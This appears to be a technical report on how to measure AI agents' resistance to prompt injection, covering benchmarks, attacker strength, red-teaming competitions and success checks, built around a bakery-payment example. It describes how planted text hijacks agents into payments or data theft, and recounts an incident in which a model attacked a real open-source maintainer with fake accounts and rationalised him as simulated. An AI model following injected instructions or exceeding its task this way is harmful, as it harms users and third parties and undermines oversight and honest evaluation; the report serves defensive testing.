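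AgentDojo reports three rates: how often the agent solves user tasks without an attack, how often it solves them under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker's goal is reached. In 2024 the best model solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute this to weak models often failing to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

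An agent that cannot operate the payment tool would therefore look secure. To check for this, *AgentDojo* also gives the agent each injection task on its own, as an ordinary request from the user, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If the bakery's agent can't send £2,000 when the owner asks, its failure to send the money to a thief is not evidence that it resisted the attack. The same paper reports that *AgentDojo* currently has over 900 task combinations.

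CAISI staff spent several days improving AgentDojo before using it for hijacking tests. They fixed bugs in the scenarios, added asynchronous execution, and connected it to Inspect, an open evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They also gave the agent a command line in a Linux container, an isolated system that stood in for the user's computer. Finally, they added attacker goals that involved running untrusted programs, stealing data in bulk and phishing, and the agent often complied with all three.

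CAISI's public version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, carries the institute's earlier name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to its catalogue entry, the team also removed some low-quality tasks. AgentDojo's maintainers have since adopted most of the bug fixes and the bulk-theft tasks. AgentDojo scores from different years may therefore come from different sets of tasks.

*AgentDyn* (2026) keeps AgentDojo's structure but uses tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. These tasks are a useful test of defences that fix the plan before the agent reads any outside data. Such a defence can block an injected payment, but may also stop the agent from doing ordinary work it couldn't plan in advance.

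*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulated world. It has more than 50 environments across 14 domains, including imitations of Gmail, PayPal and Slack with working web pages and databases. The harness can reset an environment to any saved state and replay a run with the same results. The accompanying benchmark has 6,682 tasks, 3,876 of them attacks. The project took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours, so few testers could build something similar for their own product.

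DTap also lets an attacker tamper with tool descriptions and skills, as well as plant text in emails and files. A skill is a stored set of instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of job. Attacks through tools and skills succeeded more often than attacks through data in the environment. A harness that only plants text in data therefore probably understates the risk to an agent that installs tools from strangers.

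Some of DTap's attacks combine several entries that look harmless separately. In one, the attacker changes an emergency contact in one place, adds a payment to that contact in another, and uses a calendar note to get the agent to work through the list. The scenario above would miss a similar attack on the bakery that changed Harrow Mill's saved account number and left the invoice alone.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often refused only after carrying out a harmful action. They suspect that these agents send several tool calls in one batch, which gives them little chance to consider the consequences of each call.

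AgentDojo's tools change a shared state, and its attacks are placed inside emails and files. Chen and colleagues' criticism that it is static and appends attacks to fixed tool outputs therefore seems too harsh. Still, a few dozen Python functions are a limited imitation of a bank or an office.

### Did the agent see the attack?

Suppose the bakery's agent searches the wrong folder, finds no invoice and tells the owner so. The agent never read the planted passage, so the run doesn't show how it would have responded. A simple count would still record a defeated attack, because the attacker got nothing.

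Let e be the share of runs in which the agent reads the planted text, and v the share of those runs in which the attack succeeds. If an unread attack can't succeed, then

attack success rate = e × v.

If the agent opens the invoice in 60 out of 100 runs and sends the attacker money in 15, the attack success rate is 15% across all runs. The rate is 25% among the 60 runs in which the agent opens the invoice, which are the only runs that test its resistance.

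Wang and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by running the same purchase attack on the BrowserUse agent from four starting points: the shop's home page, the search results, the product page and the planted instruction itself. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs from the home page and 97.2% of runs from the instruction. If the agent was equally easy to fool in both cases, e was about 0.708 / 0.972 ≈ 0.73, so roughly a quarter of the runs from the home page went wrong before the agent reached the attack. Their reading of the logs supports this explanation.

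An agent that gets better at finding its way around a shop will have a higher attack success rate, even if its resistance to attacks stays the same. Wang and colleagues therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on the threat to more capable agents.

To check whether the model was exposed to the planted text, the tester can put a unique string in the text and search the log for it. A run shouldn't be discarded if a safeguard removed the text before the model read it, because the defence worked. The harness should therefore record both whether a tool returned the text and whether the text reached the model. A run also counts as a successful defence if the agent refuses to open a suspicious file, but not if it can't find the file.

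Testers can also design the environment so that the agent always sees the attack. Anthropic selected 129 such environments for its browser tests. This lets testers measure v directly, and an agent can't look safe just because it was too clumsy to reach the attack. The results don't show how often an agent would come across an attack in ordinary use, which depends on where attackers publish and what users ask for.

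### How details of the scenario change the rate

An attack is more likely to succeed if its goal resembles the user's own. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only the goal in the template of a planted product review. When the review promoted another product of the kind the user wanted, the attack succeeded 70.8% of the time against BrowserUse and 79.2% against a second agent, NanoBrowser. The rates were 30.6% and 27.8% when it promoted a product from a different category, and 5.6% and 27.8% when the goal wasn't a purchase.

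The bakery scenario is a demanding test because the owner and the attacker both want a payment made. An instruction to delete her calendar would stand out much more. AgentDojo's pairing method produces both kinds of case, so the average depends on the mix. Real attackers can choose goals that suit the documents they tamper with, so an average over all pairs may well understate their chances of success.

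Even a star rating can change how often an attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues paired one malicious review with either a matching low rating or a contradictory high one. Against GPT-5, the attack succeeded 55.6% of the time with the low rating but only 19.4% with the high one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 86.1% of the time with either rating. A real attacker writes the review and sets the rating together, so a tester who left a high default rating in place would have underestimated the attack's success rate against GPT-5 by almost two thirds.

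The models in these experiments date from 2025, and current ones resist injections far better, so the absolute rates are out of date. Testers still have to consider how well the attack fits the task and whether the surrounding details are consistent.

### Models that recognise a test

In July 2026, AI agents in a UK AISI test took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and agents took unauthorised action in 10 of those runs. There were 19 such actions in total, of which 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

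Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at 9 of its 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as it usually did at the time, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general releases were off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

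The model attacked the maintainer to complete its assigned task, and nobody had planted an instruction for it to find. It repeatedly described the maintainer, a real person, as part of the simulation.

Mythos 5 behaves very differently in everyday work. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It calls the rate for Mythos 5 comparable. The everyday rate and the hacking challenge rate use different units and cover different behaviour, so their ratio would not be meaningful. But they do show that a rate from a hard hacking challenge reveals little about everyday work, and vice versa.

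Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined what had gone wrong at UK AISI. They resumed the session just before the attack, with a language model simulating the tools so that nothing could reach the internet. In long tasks, a model receives a summary of its earlier work. They edited this summary to include up to 16 clues or statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

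After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered a direct question by saying that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still carried on with the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section forbidding the attack, the model went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. A chat harness that checked only the model's answers to the questions would have passed it in most of these cases.

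The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have one. In 12%, it cited the date, apparently because 2026 looked like the future. Järviniemi and colleagues found no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real, and they call the pattern motivated reasoning.

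Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two ways recognising a test can distort its result. A model with simulation awareness says that its surroundings are fake. It may then do things it would avoid in real life, which would make the test overstate the danger. A model with evaluation awareness suspects that somebody is checking its conduct and may behave unusually well, so the test would understate the danger.

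Both problems appeared when Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Mythos 5.1) and 0% (Opus 5.5) of runs. The newer models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The team therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of the test.

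GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but its output described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. The attack rate might be lower on a real network. The attempts still broke the rules of the exercise, so they were failures whether or not the model had identified the environment as fake.

GPT-5.5 scored 0%, like Opus 5.5, but its result is less reassuring. It stopped mainly because of a practical obstacle, according to its stated reasons, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might get past the obstacle. Opus 4.8 scored 8%, but 153 of its 200 runs ended early because the model filled its context window, the maximum text it can process at once. Longer runs could have produced more attacks. Testers have to read the logs to tell whether a low score reflects restraint, a practical obstacle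 or runs that ended early.

A model may also describe its surroundings as simulated when they are real. In September, Anthropic reported a separate group of incidents in which Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, in which OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real.

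An agent in an injection test can become suspicious for two reasons, which the tester should separate. The bakery's agent may be reacting to the strange instruction in the invoice, in which case it might react the same way to a real attack, and the suspicion is part of its defence. Or it may have noticed that the bank has only one customer and every balance is a round number, clues that would be absent in real use. Clean runs, which contain no attack, help separate the two, because an agent that calls the environment fake during one must be reacting to something other than an attack.

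### Making the environment more convincing

The simplest way to make a test environment more convincing is to fill it with realistic data. A test set in a bakery, for example, could include a folder with several years of invoices, some of them duplicates or badly scanned, and a bank account that shows rent, wages and an occasional refund. AgentDojo uses dummy data written partly by hand and partly by language models, whose output was then inspected. A tester can also show a model the environment before adding any attacks, ask what looks artificial, and fix those details.

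Better data may not be enough for models that are good at spotting simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often, and are still working to make the simulation more realistic. A live internet connection would remove many of the clues that an environment is simulated, but it is hard to justify for tests of this kind after the July incident.

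A test can also start from a real session. A developer could take the record of an agent paying a real bill, replace the personal details, plant an instruction in the file and let a new model continue from there. UK AISI's follow-up similarly resumed the transcript of the original incident. OpenAI has used internal traffic from staff working with Codex, its coding agent, to simulate deployment and forecast misaligned behaviour.

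A recording contains replies only to the tool calls that the original agent made. When the new agent makes a different call, the harness has to generate a reply. UK AISI used a language model for this and gave it information from the original transcripts. But a generated reply may contradict an earlier one and reveal the simulation, and in an injection test the planted text could hijack the model simulating the tools. Recordings of real sessions also contain private information. During the incident investigation, only a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted transcripts.

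Testers can also search the model's written reasoning for statements that it is in a test, and report the failure rate separately for runs with and without them. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't detect suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Asking the model afterwards gives answers that are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked about the purpose of the exercise. It may have suspected a test all along, or the question may have given it the idea.

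Discarding every run in which the agent shows suspicion would also bias the result. If clumsy attacks arouse more suspicion, the remaining runs will contain mostly subtle ones, and the failure rate will rise even though the agent hasn't changed. Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity when judging how reliable its alignment tests are, which might reveal suspicion that never appears in the text. Outside testers usually can't do this because they lack access to the model's weights, but they can run the same attacks in a plain environment and a more realistic one. The plain environment is a poor guide to real use if the failure rates differ. Similar rates make the result somewhat more trustworthy, though the model may have recognised both environments as tests.

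## Where the attacks come from

Once the environment is ready, the tester needs an attacker's instruction to put in the gap left in the bakery's invoice. The tester can take one from a fixed list, have an attacker write one for this particular agent, or reuse attacks from a public competition. With the same model, this choice alone can raise the attack success rate from 11% to 81%.

### Fixed lists

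A static attack set is a list of attacks written before the target system is known. AgentDojo includes such attacks, each a template with a slot for the attacker's goal, so the harness can use the same attack in hundreds of scenarios. Static sets take few resources to run and give every system the same attacks, so they are a good way to notice when a new release has become easier to fool.

A low attack success rate on a static set applies only to the attacks in that set. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on known attacks but not on GPT-Red's attacks.

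Static sets also tend to be narrow. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts injections into 34 techniques in six classes. A technique is the way the attacker builds the planted text, whatever its goal or hiding place. The benchmarks that researchers usually use to test defences cover only two to four of these classes.

A gap in coverage can only flatter the system. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the system survives the best attacks of class c. A sensible attacker picks the class with the lowest R. If the test includes only some of the classes, then

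lowest R among the tested classes ≥ lowest R among all classes.

The two sides are equal only if the test happens to include a class as weak as the weakest.

### CAISI's held-out test

In January 2025, CAISI published the clearest demonstration that static attack sets can mislead. It tested an AgentDojo agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor did. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. A developer with only these results could have announced a large gain in security.

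CAISI's staff and colleagues from UK AISI then held a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to test it. They developed new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment, then ran those attacks on Workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Holding tasks back matters because an attacker who works on one task for long enough may find wording that works only on that task. These attacks had to succeed on tasks the attackers had not used. The model was the same throughout, so the experiment shows how well people can tailor attacks to one model, but not whether those attacks would work on another.

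The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without knowing the environment in detail. The model is two years old, so the 81% figure doesn't show how current systems would perform, but the size of the jump is still a good reason to distrust a low score on old attacks.

Published defences have fared no better. Damianakis and Psounis recount that adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve defences, although most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

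### Attackers that adapt

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two abilities that the word "adaptive" covers. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries an attack, watches what the agent does, and revises it. An attacker can have one ability without the other, so a tester who reports an "adaptive" attack needs to say which abilities the attacker had.

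Automated attackers often revise their attacks by search. One language model writes an attack, the harness runs the agent, and a second model scores how close the agent came to the attacker's goal. The first model then rewrites the attack using the score and the log. The two search methods that He and colleagues used make about 250 attempts on each task, which is practical for a test but too slow to produce thousands of attacks.

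Reinforcement learning is cheaper at that scale. The attacker model practises on many scenarios, and its training makes successful kinds of attack more likely. In a common version, the model writes a group of candidate attacks for the same goal, and each earns a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The training program then compares each reward with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

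A = (r − μ) / σ

If two of eight candidates succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The program then makes attacks like the successes more likely and those like the failures less likely.

Shade, the Gray Swan attacker behind Anthropic's coding and desktop tests, combines search, reinforcement learning and human suggestions. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan trains it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the newest ones. Gray Swan's stronger version of Shade did better against all four models in the coding test, but by very different amounts. These are success rates per attempt, with thinking on and probes off:

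| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 goes from second best to worst. Somebody choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 would draw opposite conclusions from the two attackers.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 complicates the comparison. The older model answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, including every one where the stronger attacker succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and no attack worked on any of them. Since Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, it may work better against Opus 4.8. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 could well succeed more often.

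Anthropic's browser test is consistent with this. Its testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models, so for those models the attacks were close to a static set. With safeguards off, 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Opus 4.8 had taken over as a fallback in 11% of the attempts, and these accounted for 20 of the successes. The success rate was roughly one in six when Opus 4.8 took over and less than one in a hundred when it did not. The attempts that triggered the fallback may also have been more dangerous, so the model's age probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

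### A protocol for defences that block tool calls

Several recent defences put a check between the model and its tools without changing the model. If the agent tries to pay a stranger, the check blocks the payment, whatever persuaded the agent to make it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have tested these defences mostly on static sets of attacks, the same method that had made earlier defences look strong.

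A protocol from June 2026 gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence's rules. The attacker may refine the wording, disguise where data came from, talk the user into approving a harmful action, or look for leaks that the rules don't cover. The tester measures how often the harmful action goes through, how much ordinary work the agent still completes, how often the defence asks the user for approval, and how much computing it adds.

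Narisetty and colleagues first tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and did a fixed set of AgentDojo tasks three times. Progent's weakness is that a language model updates the permissions during the task. The adaptive attack tried to get that model to permit the harmful action.

| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
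|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was a weak test. It used one hand-written template, designed around the defence but not revised after each failure. On average, it succeeded less often than the standard attack, which a real attacker could also have used. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant for the permissions model also made the agent less likely to follow the instructions. Taking the more successful of the two attacks in each environment gives a mean success rate of 4.8%.

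The Workspace row adds nothing to the comparison, because the agent ignored the attacks there even without Progent. The defence also reduced the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the result preliminary. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds its own security tools on this kind of defence, so an independent test would be useful.

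### Two public competitions

People still find attacks that automated methods miss, and a competition has hundreds of people searching at once. Gray Swan has run two large competitions with government institutes and AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) covers a later one limited to indirect attacks.

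| | 2025 challenge | Competition published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the results |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In 2025, participants made every model violate every policy under test. Indirect attacks had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The overall rate was 12.7%, which is higher than the roughly 3.4% of attempts that succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million) because the paper divides by user sessions, and one session can presumably contain several attempts.

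In the later competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate, so the attackers showed little sign of running out of ideas that worked.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* values such contests because dedicated people can find attacks that work against models that already resist known ones. But the attack success rate measured in a competition depends on who takes part and what they choose to attack. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the later results. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge late, when participants had already had practice, which may have inflated its rate. Prizes also affect the rate. The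 2025 challenge paid for the number and speed of successes, which rewards anyone who finds one good attack and reuses it everywhere.

In the later contest, the organisers gave the models anonymous names, shuffled them for each participant, and made the default choice of model effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the success rate showed no clear relation to the number of attackers. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, which average over beginners and experts.

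### From competition entries to a benchmark

A competition is hard to repeat because the participants learn. Gray Swan therefore saves successful attacks as a static set and runs them against new models. After the 2025 challenge, it applied a stricter judge and sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour. This produced the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which has 4,700 attacks. After the later competition, it sampled up to nine per combination, which gave 2,679 attacks.

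The benchmark in Anthropic's September system card is a different selection, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan first removed duplicates, so that an attack one participant submitted fifty times would not count fifty times. The effect of this step depends on what counts as a duplicate. In the data from the competition published in 2026, the organisers removed only exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario, so an attack with one changed letter would have stayed in.

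Gray Swan then selected attacks that transferred well, meaning they worked on several models. An attack that worked once on one model may have succeeded by chance. When the competition's organisers reran the 2,679 attacks, the 44 that had originally broken Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models at rates of 44% to 81%. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Selecting for transfer favours attacks on weaknesses that many models share. It also discards attacks that work on only one model, even though such an attack is enough for someone targeting that model.

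Anthropic also leaves out results for models that participants targeted in the competitions. When the organisers reran the attacks, those developed against Claude and GPT models succeeded again on the same model at least half of the time. The whole set of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 only 2.5% of the time. A targeted model would therefore look worse than an equally robust model that was not in the competition.

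Leaving those models out does not remove the opposite bias. Gray Swan gives participating companies the attacks that worked on their own models, for robustness research. A company could train its next model on these attacks, and that model would count as untargeted but have an advantage over a rival whose developer never received such data.

### When a benchmark wears out

The ART benchmark was useful for about a year. In 2025, attackers could break most agents on nearly every behaviour with 10 to 100 attempts. In 2026, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reported an attack success rate of 0.1% with one attempt and still near zero with 100. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that Anthropic has since retired ART because Claude models had nearly saturated it.

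A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the limit that it can no longer distinguish between models. If two of 4,700 attacks succeed against one model and four succeed against another, the difference means very little. The tester also can't tell whether the models now resist injection in general or only the attacks of 2025.

Gray Swan holds new competitions to refresh its set of attacks. On the current set, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 is already down to 0.1% for a single attempt, while for most models from other companies it is between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. The set may soon be too easy for Claude but still useful for testing other companies' models. Refreshing the set also means that scores from different editions are no longer comparable.

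### The same attack, thousands of times

A large collection of successful attacks can contain very few techniques. For example, ten differently worded emails that pretend to come from the user's bank all use the same technique. The number of techniques matters because developers often save successful attacks and train the next model on them.

He and colleagues tested this with two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. On 560 practice tasks, PISmith succeeded against the small model Qwen3-4B on 68.75% and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. PISmith also collected slightly more against a second model, Llama-8B. He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection of attacks, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training, in which the model copies recorded examples of good behaviour. They then ran three unfamiliar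 attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three worked on.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

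*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four cases. Only the first of those three differences is large, and the other two amount to one or two tasks. Zorz also notes that the team picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment is good evidence that more attacks don't reliably make an agent safer, but weak evidence that they make it less safe.

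He and colleagues suspect that the attackers kept reusing a few techniques. This is plausible because the formula for A above gives the same reward for the thousandth use of a trick as for the first use of a new one. Both attackers have extra terms that encourage variety, but these measure variety of wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that the attacker could satisfy its variety term by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

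To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and reduced the descriptions to a short dictionary of strategies. Another model then graded how completely this dictionary explained a set of unrelated attacks, on a scale they converted to run from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. He and colleagues' own attacker reached about 0.60. It earns an additional reward of

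success × (1 − E),

where success is 1 or 0 and E is the grade for how fully the existing dictionary explains the new attack. A familiar trick earns almost nothing extra, however the attacker words it. The comparison somewhat favours their attacker, which trained on a reward built from the same kind of grade.

In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis describe, researchers added automated attacks clustered on two templates to a model's training, and its failure rate on an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. OpenAI's GPT-Red also converged on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. People repeat strategies too. In the competition published in 2026, one participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

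Duplicate attacks distort a failure rate as well as a training set. Suppose a tester has 1,000 attacks that all work, where 900 are rewordings of one technique and the other 100 use ten different techniques. If the developer blocks the common technique, the attack success rate falls from 100% to 10%, even though ten of the eleven techniques still work.

Damianakis and Psounis report technique coverage, the share of known techniques with at least one successful attack, alongside the success rate. Their attacker tries each type of attack in a taxonomy and then reworks the ones that failed. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, it succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques, while none of the attackers they compared it with exceeded 65%. Trying a wider range of attacks can lower the success rate. In another team's test that they cite, an attacker that only refined what already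 worked found 24 distinct vulnerabilities with a 45.5% success rate, while one that only explored new attacks found 81 with a 40.0% success rate.

Even a capable adaptive attacker can overlook the best technique. Damianakis and Psounis quote a test in which an attacker with 150 attempts per scenario broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios, while an attacker restricted to a single family of techniques broke it in 64%. A test that covers every technique in a taxonomy still misses techniques that nobody has thought of. Damianakis and Psounis's attacker also uses one technique at a time, although real injections usually combine several.

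### How strong should the attacker be?

Researchers disagree about whether a high success rate from a very strong attacker overstates the real risk. Some doubt Shade's results because it made 200 attempts per scenario and was trained on the test scenarios. Participants in the competition published in 2026 could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action they had to trigger. A static set of attacks understates the risk, because a determined attacker doesn't give up when a well-known trick fails.

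The objection to 200 attempts seems the weaker of the two. An attacker can buy the same product, practise on a private account, and send the victim only the one email that works. The developer might notice odd traffic from the practice account, but not if the model is open and the attacker runs it on their own computer. CAISI's attacks also worked in environments they weren't developed in, so this kind of practice can help an attacker.

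Training an attacker on the exact test scenarios is harder to defend as realistic, because the attacker learns about the victim's task and files, which it would not learn by practicing on another account. A tester can remove this advantage by keeping the test scenarios out of the attacker's training.

The static rate is a reasonable floor for a competent attacker, who can always fall back on the old attacks, but the strong attacker's rate is not a ceiling. The competition's organisers call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injection, but those rates include beginners' failed attempts, and an expert could easily exceed them. The earlier version of Shade also looked like a very strong attacker until Gray Swan trained a better one. Damianakis and Psounis are more careful, and say their results are neither an estimate of real-world risk nor a limit on what other attackers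 could achieve.

### Reporting more than one attacker

The practical answer is to run both kinds of attack and describe each well enough for readers to judge it. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark with an open competition for automated attackers and defenders, has 10 scenarios for development and another 21 held out for evaluation. The developer of the email assistant could do something similar with 60 scenarios, giving the attacker 20 to practise on and holding back 40. Suppose the 40 give these results:

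| Attack | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| Known attacks from a static set | 1 of 40 |
| Attacks developed on the 20 practice scenarios, then left unchanged | 6 of 40 |
| Attacker who revises each attack, with up to 15 emails per scenario | 14 of 40 |

The developer could truthfully publish an attack success rate of 2.5%, 15% or 35%. Writing attacks for this assistant raises the rate from 2.5% to 15%, and revising them on the scenario itself raises it to 35%. The developer claimed that an attacker with 15 emails would succeed in fewer than 2% of scenarios. Only the last row tests that claim, and the assistant does not meet it.

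Each rate should be reported with the number of attempts the attacker made per scenario, what it saw after each one, and whether it had trained against this model or an older one. The number of attempts can mislead on its own, because some attackers use far more computation on each. Damianakis and Psounis report that, with training included, one attempt takes 0.6 seconds of processor time for their attacker and between 2.9 and 14.5 seconds for three others. They therefore compare attackers using equal amounts of computation.

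Testers should also report what they held back. CAISI held back user tasks, which shows whether an attack works when the user asks for something else. A study by He and colleagues used one benchmark for training and another for testing, which is a harder split because the tools and environments change too. To test new attacker goals, a tester has to hold back some goals as well. Once the developer has studied the 14 failures and fixed the assistant, those 40 scenarios no longer count as held out, and the next version has to be tested on new ones.

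## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The developer of the email assistant counted 14 broken scenarios out of 40. That count depended on the success check, the rule or program that determines after every run whether the attacker reached the goal. A carelessly written success check can produce a misleading failure rate even when the environment and the attacks are good.

### Checking the bakery's payments

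A program can check whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the final state of the environment or searching the log of tool calls. If no program can decide, a language model or a person can read the full transcript of the run. Testers should generally prefer these checks in that order, because programs give the same verdict every time, while language models can vary and people are slow and often disagree. Careful human labels are still the standard for testing the other checks.

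In the bakery scenario, a program would look for the stolen £2,000 in the attacker's account, which ends in 9921. Nothing the agent says can change the result. But such a check can be too exact. *AgentArmor* (2025), a paper on a defence against injection, points out that AgentDojo's checks count an attack as failed if the agent misspells the attacker's email address or forwards all but one of the emails. If the bakery's agent typed 9912 instead of 9921 and the bank rejected the payment, the owner would keep her money only because of a typing error.

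The final state can also hide an action that the agent later undid. Suppose the agent sends the £2,000 and then cancels the payment. Whether the attack succeeded depends on whether a real bank would have allowed the cancellation. Some actions can't be undone, but the agent can still delete the evidence. In CAISI's ransom task, the agent deletes the email it used to send the user's files to the attacker, so a program that checks only the sent folder would find nothing. It is safer to check the attacker's inbox, or a ledger that the agent can add to but not edit.

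A search of the log finds actions the agent has undone, but the result depends on the search term. The table compares the state check with a search for "9921" in everything the agent wrote.

| What the agent does | £2,000 in the attacker's account at the end? | "9921" in the agent's output? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Pays nothing to the attacker and quotes the planted text in a warning to the owner | No | Yes |
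| Pays the attacker, then cancels the payment | No | Yes |
| Types 9912 by mistake, and the bank rejects the payment | No | No |

The text search counts the helpful warning as a successful attack and misses the typing error. A search for any payment call to an account other than Harrow Mill's would flag the other three runs but not the warning.

Published benchmarks have made similar mistakes. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that removes suspicious instructions from tool results. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter reduced the attack success rate to zero on AgentDojo but only to 16.33% on Agent Security Bench. The paper attributes the remaining successes to Agent Security Bench's success check, which counts any call to a listed attack tool, although several of those tools do nothing harmful. This explanation favors the filter's developers,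 but a harmless call is still poor evidence that an attack succeeded.

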